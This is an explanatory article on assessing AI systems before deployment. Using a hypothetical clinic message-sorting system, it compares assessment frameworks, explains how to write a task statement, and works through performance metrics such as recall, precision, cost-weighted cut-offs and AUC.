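# Technical assessment criteria for AI systems: task, performance, robustness and transparency

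## What a technical assessment examines

In a technical assessment, an organisation applies stated criteria to an artificial intelligence (AI) system to decide whether it is fit to deploy on real cases. The organisation may be the company that built the system, a buyer, a regulator or an outside examiner. The criteria vary between rulebooks, but much of their content concerns task, performance, robustness and transparency. The *task* is what the system is meant to do, on which inputs, for whom and under which conditions. *Performance* is how well the system does the task. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when circumstances change. *Transparency* is the availability of suitable information about how the system works, what its limits are and what effects its owners intend it to have.

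In a hypothetical example, a group of clinics receives 10,000 messages a day from patients. Most are about appointments, repeat prescriptions and bills, and can wait. About 2%, or 200 a day, are urgent, such as reports of chest pain or a bad reaction to a new drug. Nurses currently read all the messages in order of arrival. The clinics are considering an AI system that would read each message as it comes in and flag the urgent ones for a nurse.

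### The model and the system around it

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, describes an AI system in layers. At the core is the model, a mathematical object that machine learning has produced from data. The clinics' model, which has learned to recognise urgency, takes the text of a message and returns a number between 0 and 1. The model and the steps that prepare its input and process its output form what the catalogue calls the AI component. In the clinics' case, these steps include stripping out email signatures and turning any number above a cut-off into a flag. Around the component is ordinary software, such as the message portal, the nurse's screen and an alarm that goes off if the model stops responding. The assessment covers the whole path from input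 to output in its setting, which the catalogue calls the AI application.

The choice of outer boundary is partly a matter of judgement. In their example of a pedestrian detector inside a self-driving car, the software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency belongs to the application, while the software that plans the route does not. For the clinics, a wider boundary that includes the nurses' procedures makes sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives some support for this. It defines an AI system by its outputs, meaning predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, and adds that such systems are inherently "socio-technical", because human behaviour and social context affect how they work. If the model correctly flags a message at nine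 in the morning but the staff rota leaves the flagged queue unread until four, the system as a whole has failed.

Model-level tests are nevertheless more familiar. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that a recent example, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, grades models' performance in selected areas on exclusive data. Such a grade helps a buyer choose between models but contains no information about the rota. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and academic partners, distinguishes three layers of evaluation: the outputs and functions of the system or its components, its interaction with the user, and its effects on wider society. The study found that existing methods concentrate on the model and so tend to miss failures that appear only in use.

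### Assessment, evaluation and audit

Practitioners use these three words loosely, and sometimes for the same activity. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and defines AI evaluation as measuring and predicting how a system behaves and affects society, so that people can decide whether and how to use it. It also finds that the term "capability evaluation" has different meanings in different communities. Developers and regulators use it for testing whether a system is safe to release, while companies considering adoption use it for testing whether the system can take over a particular job. A buyer who mistakes the first kind of report for the second could badly misjudge whether the system can do the job.

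Gabriel and colleagues describe three steps in an evaluation, each involving a choice about values: selecting a target, turning it into a concrete test or metric, and comparing the result with a threshold or aim. The clinics might choose missed emergencies as their target, measure the share of the 200 daily urgent messages that the system fails to flag, and accept no more than some fixed share. Measurement can inform these choices, but people still have to make them. For example, they must decide whether "urgent" means that the patient needs a call within the hour or within the day, and how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack.

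From here on, a technical assessment means the larger activity that draws on evaluations, documents and inspection of how people will use the system, and ends in a judgement about whether the system is fit for deployment. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, distinguishes evaluations that check a maker's claims from those that test a system against independent criteria. If the vendor advertises that its product catches 95% of urgent messages from adults writing in English, the clinics can check that, and the answer is close to a yes or a no. NTIA points out that consumer protection law already offers remedies against false claims. But even a true claim may not show that the product meets the clinics' needs, because they also treat children and may need it to catch more than 95% of urgent messages.

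*Audit* has the least settled meaning of the three words. It comes from accounting and usually means a structured examination of a system or the organisation behind it, often by someone who did not build the system. NTIA quotes a description of AI audits by Raji, Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini that covers accuracy targets, discrimination, privacy, transparency, legal compliance, labour practices and energy use, so the word alone gives little idea of what an auditor examined. An audit may concentrate on records and procedures, and an evaluation on outputs. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing approaches cover both how a system was developed and what it produces. Both matter for the clinics, because a good test result means less if nobody can tell which messages the vendor trained on.

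### Why the period before deployment matters

Some of this work should continue for as long as the system runs. The period before deployment is special because the clinics can still refuse the system, send it back for changes or limit it to some kinds of message, and no patient has yet been harmed. Once nurses trust the flags and leave the other messages for later, errors can harm patients. If the system misses 5% of urgent messages, that is 10 patients a day, or 140 if nobody notices a pattern for two weeks.

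Agencies also have less bargaining power once they sign a contract. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* advises agencies to write enforceable performance standards, audit provisions and termination rights into the contract before acquiring any system. The Council also calls for rigorous independent validation instead of reliance on the vendor's claims, particularly where an error could lead to wrongful detention.

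Medicine has a sensible way of dealing with the limits on what assessors can learn before deployment. ITU (2023), a technical report on health AI from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, arranges the evidence in stages. In algorithmic validation, developers test the system on stored data, including data from outside the organisation that built it, and compare it with the current standard of care. Clinical validation follows, with a study that has a relevant comparator and a meaningful endpoint. Deployment and ongoing evaluation come last. The clinics could begin by running the system over last year's messages, where nobody acts on the flags. They could then let some nursing teams use the flags while others keep reading in order of arrival, and compare how long urgent patients wait for a call. That second stage already affects real patients, so it is better to think of exposure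 increasing with the evidence than of a sharp divide between before and after deployment.

### What the main frameworks list

Several bodies have published lists of the properties an assessor should examine. They wrote them for different purposes, which explains much of the variation between the lists.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing risk, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first is "valid and reliable", which means that the system does what its intended use requires and keeps doing so. The other six are safety; security and resilience (the ability to withstand or recover from unexpected events); accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the others,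 because validity is a necessary condition of trustworthiness. For example, a message sorter that cannot recognise a heart attack is useless, however well it protects patients' data. The same diagram shows "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside all the others.

This list may change. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, which dates from January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST has not yet published the new version, and it is unclear how much the fairness characteristic will change.

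The EU AI Act (2024) is a law whose Articles 9 to 15 set requirements that providers must meet for systems it classes as high-risk. *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) is an international standard that builds on an older model for ordinary software and supplies a vocabulary for specifying and measuring quality. Poretschkin and colleagues organise the Fraunhofer catalogue by six dimensions of risk. Gabriel and colleagues have the shortest list: capabilities, robustness and impact. The five lists compare as follows when sorted by the four concerns.

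| Framework | Task | Performance | Robustness | Transparency | Also listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | No separate entry; intended use is part of the definition of validation | Valid and reliable (accuracy) | Part of valid and reliable; related to resilience | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Safe; secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
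| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Intended purpose, the reference point for the requirements | Accuracy | Robustness | Technical documentation; record-keeping; transparency and information for deployers | Risk management; data governance; human oversight; cybersecurity |
| ISO/IEC | One or more tasks for each system | Functional correctness | Robustness, under reliability | Transparency, under usability and under satisfaction | Functional adaptability; user controllability; intervenability; societal and ethical risk mitigation; general software qualities such as security |
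| Poretschkin and colleagues | A profile of the system's functionality and intended context | Reliability under normal conditions | Robustness, under reliability | Transparency for users and affected people; transparency for experts; auditability | Fairness; autonomy and control; safety and security; data protection |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Intended tasks, within capabilities | Capabilities | Robustness | No entry | Impact |

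Task is the odd one out. It is rarely on the list of properties, and for a good reason: nobody scores a system on its task. The task is what makes the other words measurable. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with machine translation, where a common metric called BLEU compares the machine's version with a human translator's on a scale from 0 to 100. A German standardisation roadmap that they cite recommends at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A system with a score of 40 is therefore good enough or not depending on what one wants to translate. Some regulators do give purpose an entry of its own. OCC (2026), a framework for examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, begins its list of components with "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use". (The framework's subject is "super intelligence", or SI,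 a label that in this context includes tools for everyday work such as fraud detection and customer service. The same label now heads NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the institute's AI topic page, which it last modified in September 2026.)

Performance has more names than the other criteria. ISO/IEC avoid the word because it is too general, and prefer "functional correctness", the degree to which a system provides correct results with the precision that users need. They add that machine learning systems do not usually achieve this in all circumstances, so an assessor should expect some errors and measure how often they occur. In ordinary software, by contrast, a wrong answer is normally a bug to fix.

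Frameworks share the term "robustness" but classify it differently. ISO/IEC and the Fraunhofer catalogue place it under reliability, NIST treats robustness and accuracy as contributors to validity, and Gabriel and colleagues make reliability a part of robustness. Anyone comparing "reliability" scores from two reports should check which classification each report uses.

Transparency is missing from the shortest list, and Burden and colleagues leave explainability out of their definition of evaluation. The omission is understandable, because performance and robustness are aspects of behaviour, which an assessor can learn about by running the system and counting. Test runs cannot show whether anyone has warned the nurses that the system ignores attached photographs, so the assessor has to look at documents and talk to people to find out. NIST's playbook, a companion to the framework, does suggest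 metrics for transparency, but they concern whether people have access to the information they need. NIST also gives the best argument for keeping transparency on the list, which is that it is hard to determine whether an opaque system is accurate, private, secure or fair, even though a transparent system is not necessarily any of these.

What Gabriel and colleagues call "impact" does not correspond exactly to any of the four concerns. Part of it belongs under transparency, if transparency includes the intended consequences of deployment. If the clinics write down in advance that urgent patients should hear from a nurse within an hour, they can compare the actual effects with that goal. The rest, such as effects on the economy or the natural environment, is mostly beyond what a single buyer can assess.

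None of these frameworks uses exactly the set of task, performance, robustness and transparency. The closest is perhaps AIC4, a catalogue for cloud-based AI services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, it addresses robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias. The set of four is a way of organising the material and has no official standing.

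### Fairness, privacy and security

The final column of the comparison includes items that few people would want to leave out, but the frameworks disagree on whether fairness, privacy and security need their own criteria. CHAI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist* (2024), from the Coalition for Health AI, has separate areas for fairness, safety, and privacy and security, alongside usefulness and transparency. The EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in a single article and deals with bias under data governance. ISO/IEC lists fairness and privacy as parts of societal and ethical risk mitigation.

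Much of the disagreement goes away when one looks at what an assessor would do. Fairness, for example, can be tested as part of performance. Suppose the message sorter misses 10 of the day's 200 urgent messages, or 5%. If 30 of the 200 are in Spanish and 6 of the 10 misses are among them, the system misses 20% of urgent messages in Spanish and about 2.4% of the others. The assessor finds this fairness problem by splitting the results of an ordinary performance test by group, which NIST suggests as part of measuring accuracy.

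But the test covers only people who appear in the data. NIST warns that a system whose predictions are fairly balanced across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities or without good internet access. Patients who cannot use the message portal send no messages, so they cannot be counted among the misses. If the clinics move nurses from the telephone to the flagged queue, those patients will wait longer, and an assessor who only compares error rates across groups will not see it.

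The four concerns also cover only part of security. A patient might learn that the words "chest pain" bring a quick reply and put them in every message. A robustness test can show whether the system still performs well on such manipulated input. The test would not cover theft of the stored messages, which could happen without affecting the accuracy of the flags. Privacy fits the four concerns least well, since a system can do its task well under all conditions, with full documentation, while exposing medical details that it did not need to keep. Transparency helps an assessor discover this practice but does not make it acceptable.

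Separate entries are also useful even where the tests overlap. NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and a good average is less likely to hide a weakness that has its own heading and a named person responsible for it. But separate headings can suggest that the characteristics are independent when they are not. NIST notes that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which affects fairness. Poretschkin and colleagues add that publishing a model's settings for transparency can expose it to new attacks. If the clinics delete names, ages and medical histories from the messages before the model reads them, they protect their patients' privacy but may also remove the detail that made a message urgent. The privacy officer and the person measuring missed emergencies should therefore assess the same version of the system.

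## Stating the task

Before anyone can measure how well the message sorter works, the clinics have to write down what it is supposed to do. Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro, who reviewed AI test campaigns for the OECD, describe an evaluation in three steps. The evaluator defines a task, gives a system a set of inputs for it, and measures the quality of the outputs, usually against reference answers. A poor definition makes the other two steps unreliable. Between 1997 and 2004, NIST ran a campaign in which systems sorted news reports by topic. It ended after three rounds, partly because the goals were too ambitious for the technology of the time and partly because the central concepts were vague. People who disagree about whether a report on a trial has the same topic as a report on the crime will also disagree about whether the system sorted it correctly.

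### The parts of a task statement

A task statement starts with the inputs. "Patient messages" is too loose, because a system that handles one kind of text well may not handle another. Messina and colleagues list a 2020–2022 campaign on cooking-recipe chatbots in which systems built for set tasks succeeded about 60% of the time, while success in open conversation fell below 30%. The clinics should therefore say who writes the messages, in which languages, and through which channel.

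The clinics need to define what a flag means as an output. In a vendor's brochure, "urgent" might mean anything from a heart attack to a prescription that runs out tomorrow, depending on the section. The clinics decide that a message is urgent if a nurse should call the patient within an hour. They also decide that the system will answer yes or no rather than rank the whole queue, which would need a different test.

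The users are the nurses who act on the flags. The statement should also mention patients, who never see the flags but bear the consequences. Operating conditions include the volume of messages, the time available and how often someone checks the flagged queue.

Exclusions are the cases the system should not handle. Each one needs a person or service assigned to handle it. If the system cannot read photographs and nobody has decided who will, a patient who sends a picture of a spreading rash may wait longer than before the clinics bought the system.

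The next part of the task statement is how serious each kind of error is. Suppose that one version of the sorter misses 10 urgent messages a day and raises 400 false alarms, while another misses 4 and raises 700. The second version catches six more urgent messages but raises 300 more false alarms, or 50 for each extra message caught, so it is better only if a miss is more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The clinics set the ratio at 100, because a nurse can dismiss a false alarm in about a minute and 100 of them in less than two hours, so they should prefer the second version. In other jobs, the false alarm is the more serious error. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji and colleagues, discusses a system for detecting cheating in an English test, where a false alarm meant accusing an honest candidate.

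The last part describes how the job is done now, because the system has to compete with that. Measuring the nurses' performance is harder than it looks. Messina and colleagues point out that in many campaigns human performance is 100% by definition, since people wrote the reference answers and the organisers removed the cases they were unsure about. If the clinics keep only the messages on which their nurses agree, the test will be easy and won't show how often nurses make mistakes. It would be better to keep the doubtful messages and compare the nurses' original decisions with a later review by senior clinicians.

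The full statement might look like this:

| Part | Statement for the message sorter |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Text messages in English or Spanish that patients, or parents writing about their children, send through the clinics' portal; about 10,000 a day, of which about 200 are urgent |
| Outputs | A flag on every message that calls for a nurse to phone within one hour; no flag on the others |
| Users | Nurses who have had training on the system; patients do not see the flags but depend on them |
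| Operating conditions | The flag appears within one minute, including at the Monday morning peak; from 8 am to 8 pm a nurse checks the flagged queue at least every 15 minutes |
| Exclusions | Messages with photographs or in other languages go straight to a nurse; outside staffed hours the portal directs patients to an emergency line; the system does not diagnose, reply to or close any message |
| Cost of errors | One missed urgent message counts as much as 100 false alarms |
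| Present method | Nurses read every message in order of arrival; senior clinicians will review a sample from last year to find out how long urgent patients waited and how many urgent messages nurses overlooked |

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The clinics write this statement for their own use. The vendor has a similar job under the EU AI Act, where the central term is *intended purpose*. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use that the provider has in mind for the system. It includes the particular setting and conditions that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

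The Act builds on this definition when it defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. It defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before the system goes on sale or into service. The purpose therefore determines what counts as good performance, and so what belongs in the test. A sorter whose stated purpose covers only adults writing in English could pass without being tested on any messages in Spanish.

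The Act also requires providers to consider some uses outside the stated purpose. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A later change can also reopen the assessment. If an unplanned change to a system on the market alters the purpose for which the system was assessed, the Act classes it as a substantial modification.

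Since the provider writes the purpose, it might define it narrowly to avoid the duties for high-risk systems, for example by ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses, and any limits must be clear and consistent across all the materials. A customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. The guidelines will not be binding even in final form, and the high-risk rules now start to apply in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

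### Finding out what matters in a workplace

The vendor and the clinics' managers may both be unaware of what happens in the nurses' room on a busy day. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a way to find out before anyone chooses a test. The assessment team gathers documents and talks to the people who will choose, use or be affected by the system. It then turns their concerns into *constructs*, explicit definitions of the properties, behaviours or outcomes to measure, and links each construct to something observable. The team records the results in a short document called a Context Brief, along with who makes which decisions, how the system might cause the outcomes in question, and what remains uncertain.

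The example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants help hiring the controllers who run its rail operations. A purchased tool ranks the applicants, and the hiring staff can question a chatbot about them. The staff ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, which becomes a construct called productivity. They also worry that colleagues will rely on it too much and lose skills, which becomes a construct called over-reliance. In the sample brief, recruiters with many applications and little time could accept the top-ranked names by default, and the chatbot's summaries could influence their view of a candidate. The brief adds that the ranking criteria may not match the skills needed to manage disruption on the railway.

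The brief then includes questions that a test of the ranking model alone would not answer: how often recruiters override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the application before or after the summary, and whether anyone records the overrides. Holmes and colleagues separate questions that a computer test can answer from those that require watching people at work, and over-reliance under time pressure belongs to the second group.

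The procedure seems sensible, but there is little evidence yet that it leads to better decisions. The rail operator is hypothetical, so the case illustrates the method without testing it. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many organisations lack the skills or accurate internal documents the method needs. For the clinics, a modest version would still be worth a few days' work. A nurse might say, "On a bad day I'd only get to the flagged ones." The clinics would then know to measure how long unflagged messages wait, which the model's error rate would not show.

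### Task performance and capability

Testing every task separately takes a lot of resources, so evaluators may want to test for some general ability and infer the rest. In another chapter for the OECD, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo distinguish measuring task performance from measuring capabilities. Credit scoring is a task, while dealing with negation is a capability that a system might use in many tasks. They warn that a test of task performance does not, on its own, support conclusions about capabilities.

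The message sorter, for example, might catch 95% of urgent messages because most of them contain phrases such as "chest pain", even if it cannot handle negation. It would then flag "no chest pain since Tuesday, thank you" as urgent. The 95% score would still correctly describe its performance on those messages, but it would be a bad basis for assuming that the same model could summarise medical records, where the word "no" matters a great deal.

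The distinction between a task and a capability is hard to apply to existing tests. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had raters classify 36 benchmarks, competitions and datasets on 18 features, including whether the test measured a task or a capability. The sample split about evenly, but this was among the features on which raters agreed least. Object recognition, for instance, could be seen as a specific task or a general visual capability. They also found that most tests aimed at a capability did not necessarily measure it reliably, so a buyer cannot take a label such as "reasoning benchmark" as proof that the test measures reasoning.

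Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, try to find a better way to judge from a model's capabilities whether it suits a task at work. They compare a model to a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres makes it possible to predict whether they will clear the next bar. A record of clearing 85% of past attempts is of little use for this without the heights of those bars.

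The researchers took 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demanded of 18 cognitive capabilities. They dropped two capabilities because the raters did not agree on them, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because many demands tended to occur together. A statistical model then estimated each AI model's level in each group from the questions it passed and failed. The margin for a given capability is *c* − *D*, where *c* is the AI model's level and *D* is the question's demand, both on a logarithmic scale. The chance of a correct answer rises with the margins, and the smallest margin has the most effect.

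The other half of the study was about jobs. The researchers collected 539 questionnaires from workers in six occupational areas and kept 410 after quality checks. Each worker chose the five most important of 18 work activities, such as checking, researching or building rapport. For each of these, they picked five essential capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The points became weights, and the suitability score *S* of a model for an activity is a weighted average of its capability levels:

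log *S* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … , where the weights *w* add up to 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that an activity needs only factual memory and action planning, in equal parts. The six models in the study averaged 5.59 on factual memory and 1.99 on action planning, which gives a score of 3.79. If factual memory had 80% of the weight, the score would be 4.87.

The six models, three from Google and three from OpenAI, had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social cognition, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. Newer models have since replaced these six, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. Workers gave much of the weight to planning, memory and language in almost every activity, so the order of the models hardly changed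 from one activity to the next. This makes the method less useful for matching models to tasks.

The method has deeper limits, most of which Prunty and colleagues discuss. The workers rated how important a capability was, not how much of it the work required, so the scores can compare models but cannot give the probability that a model will succeed. People may also describe their own thinking badly, and an AI system may do the job in another way. The researchers' statistics recovered the known profiles of 20 simulated systems well, but the simulations used the same assumptions, so this check does not establish that the scores predict success at real work. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot. The clinics could use them to narrow ten candidate models to three, and would then need to test the three on actual messages.

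### Tasks that no system can do

All of this assumes that the task is possible. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that people who debate AI ethics or regulate AI too often skip the question of whether a system works at all. Raji and colleagues drew on 283 cases to classify how deployed systems fail. Some failures come from bad engineering, unexpected conditions after deployment or false advertising. Others occur because nobody could have built a system to do what the buyer wanted.

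They divide such tasks into two kinds. Some are conceptually impossible because there is no plausible connection between the input and the thing to predict, such as judging from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal. Others are practically impossible because the necessary data do not exist. A system that predicts where crimes will happen would need accurate records of where past crimes happened, but police have records of reports and arrests, which also depend on where officers patrol and who calls them.

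Raji and colleagues consider "fitness for intended use" an incomplete account of whether a product works, since some intended uses are impossible. An assessment that considers only the intended purpose can miss this, and a test may not expose it either. If a developer takes photographs of criminals from police files and photographs of everyone else from company websites, the data would fit the stated task, but a model could score very well by recognising the lighting rather than anything related to crime.

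The message sorter's task is possible, at least in broad terms, because nurses already do it from the same text. But a careless definition could turn it into a different task. Suppose the vendor trained the model on past messages and counted as urgent those that nurses had answered within an hour. Nurses have been reading messages in order of arrival, so many of these were answered quickly only because they arrived when the queue was short. The model would learn to predict how quickly the clinics used to respond rather than how urgent a message is, and more data of the same kind would not help.

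An assessor can recognise an impossible task in advance by asking whether the inputs contain the information that the answer depends on, and whether anyone can check the answers independently. This is a better test than asking whether a skilled person could do the task from the same inputs, which is a useful start but not decisive, because AI systems outperform people at some tasks. A task that was difficult in 2022 may be routine now, but a stronger model does not help when the information is missing.

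### General-purpose models

Stating the task is hardest when the model was not built for a particular one. The clinics might use a general-purpose language model instead of the specialised product, and instruct it to answer "urgent" or "not urgent" for each message. The same model could also write a children's story or debug a program.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why general-purpose models are harder to assess than task-specific ones. A developer who trains a model for one task has a clear target for the test, a limited range of inputs, and a procedure that others can repeat. General-purpose models learn mostly by predicting missing words in huge amounts of text. Because nobody wants the model for word prediction itself, there is no corresponding test of whether it is fit for use. Customers then adapt the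 model through instructions and further training, which can make it behave very differently on what looks like the same task.

The concept of intended purpose fits such products badly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their exposure to the AI Act. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. This settles who has to comply, but it leaves the provider to test the system for a very long list of purposes.

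Wang and colleagues would test and regulate AI systems mostly by use case. An assessor examines the model together with its instructions, users and setting, so the task statement works as before. They argue that rules for the model itself tend to rely on technical features such as size or computing power, which are easy to measure but poor guides to harm. The drawback is that assessors must repeat the work for each use. This is manageable for a clinic with one message sorter, but much less practical for a general office assistant that staff use for hundreds of small jobs, many of them unplanned.

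Testing by capability avoids some of the repetition because one set of results can inform many uses. EU law already tends towards this approach for models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. But Wang and colleagues consider the link between capability tests and specific real-world tasks "often quite tenuous", and Prunty and colleagues have not yet shown otherwise. Capability results are better for ruling models out. If a model cannot handle negation, for example, the clinics can reject it without a pilot.

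A third approach is to start from a possible harm, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, and design tests around it. It makes little sense to wait and examine each use here, because such a user would not volunteer for an assessment and the damage might be irreversible. The AI Act has a category of "systemic risk" for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice for these models requires providers to assign four roles for these risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance about them.

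Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties only when regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Weapons could plausibly meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues remain sceptical of judging harm from the model alone, without considering how people would use it, and criticise S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill, for asking developers to do so.

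These approaches suit different assessors. The provider of a general-purpose model can test the model's capabilities and its most dangerous potential uses before it has any customers. At that point the clinics have not written their instructions and the provider has never seen their messages, so the clinics have to test the instructions on those messages themselves. They have to repeat the tests if they rewrite the instructions or the provider replaces the model.

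## Measuring performance

The clinics measure how well a message sorter works by running it on messages whose urgency they have already established and counting its mistakes. For example, they could ask senior clinicians to decide which of one day's 10,000 messages are urgent, then compare the system's flags with those decisions.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Each message falls into one of four groups. A *true positive* (TP) is an urgent message that the system flags, and a *false negative* (FN) is an urgent message that it misses. A *false positive* (FP), or false alarm, is an ordinary message that it flags. A *true negative* (TN) is an ordinary message that it leaves alone. The clinics' test gives these counts:

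| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 (TP) | 490 (FP) | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 (FN) | 9,310 (TN) | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The most common metrics are ratios of these counts:

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of urgent messages that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of ordinary messages that it leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% |
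| Precision | Share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 26.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all messages that it sorts correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 94.9% |

A specificity of 95% sounds high, yet almost three flags in four are false alarms. The cause is the *base rate*, the share of messages that are urgent. Ordinary messages outnumber urgent ones by 49 to 1, so 5% of the first group is a much larger number than 90% of the second. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and base rate *b*,

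precision = *rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

If the vendor tested the same system on messages of which half were urgent, its precision would be 94.7%. The vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but precision at the clinics would still be 27%. A buyer should therefore ask for the base rate of the test data whenever a vendor quotes precision or accuracy.

Accuracy has a worse problem, because a system that never flags anything gets all 9,800 ordinary messages right and scores 98%, three points higher than the sorter, while missing every emergency. GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), written for public agencies that buy AI, gives 85–100% as a generally good range for accuracy and 70–100% for precision, with the caveat that context matters. That caveat is essential here because the system that flags nothing falls within the accuracy range, while the useful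 sorter falls below the precision range. To reach 70% precision at the same recall, the sorter would have to cut its false alarms from 490 a day to 77.

### Cut-offs and baselines

All these counts depend on the cut-off above which the software turns a score into a flag. A lower cut-off catches more urgent messages and raises more false alarms. The clinics have already decided that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, so they can compare settings by cost, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100. Suppose they try three cut-offs, of which the middle one gives the results above:

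| Setting | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | 20,000 |
| High cut-off | 40 | 196 | 97.6% | 0.58 | 4,196 |
| Middle cut-off | 20 | 490 | 94.9% | 0.41 | 2,490 |
| Low cut-off | 8 | 1,176 | 88.2% | 0.24 | 1,976 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,800 | 2.0% | 0.04 | 9,800 |

In the first four rows, accuracy falls as the system gets better for patients. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), also leads to the wrong setting because it weights misses and false alarms equally. The GovAI Coalition suggests F1 for uses such as gunshot detection, where both kinds of error matter, but it is a poor choice when one error is 100 times as bad as the other.

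The low cut-off has the lowest cost, but at a minute each, its false alarms would take nearly 20 hours of nursing time a day, compared with about eight for the middle cut-off. If the clinics cannot spare 20 hours, the flagged queue will back up and urgent patients will wait in it. A sensible choice would be the cut-off with the highest recall that the nurses can keep up with. The clinics should also choose the cut-off on one set of messages and measure performance on another, because the setting that looks best on a given day may do so partly by luck.

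Flagging nothing and flagging everything are the simplest *baselines*, or points of comparison. The clinics also need baselines that are harder to beat. If a plain search for 20 alarming phrases caught 170 urgent messages with 600 false alarms, the vendor's product would catch ten more urgent messages a day and raise 110 fewer false alarms, which may or may not justify its price. The nurses' own record is another baseline, and it also needs an adequate sample. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends that baselines be statistically robust and points out that without a baseline it is hard to know whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

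### Ranking and calibration

Some metrics assess the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots recall against the false alarm rate, 1 − specificity, for every possible cut-off. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, has a simple interpretation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half:

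AUC = P(*S*urgent > *S*ordinary) + ½ P(*S*urgent = *S*ordinary).

A coin toss gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Joining the five settings in the table above with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.96. Most of this high score (0.86 of the 0.96) comes from the part of the curve beyond the low cut-off, where the nurses would face more than 1,176 false alarms a day. AUC is useful for comparing models early on, but the clinics cannot use it to estimate how many flags to expect, because it does not depend on the base rate.

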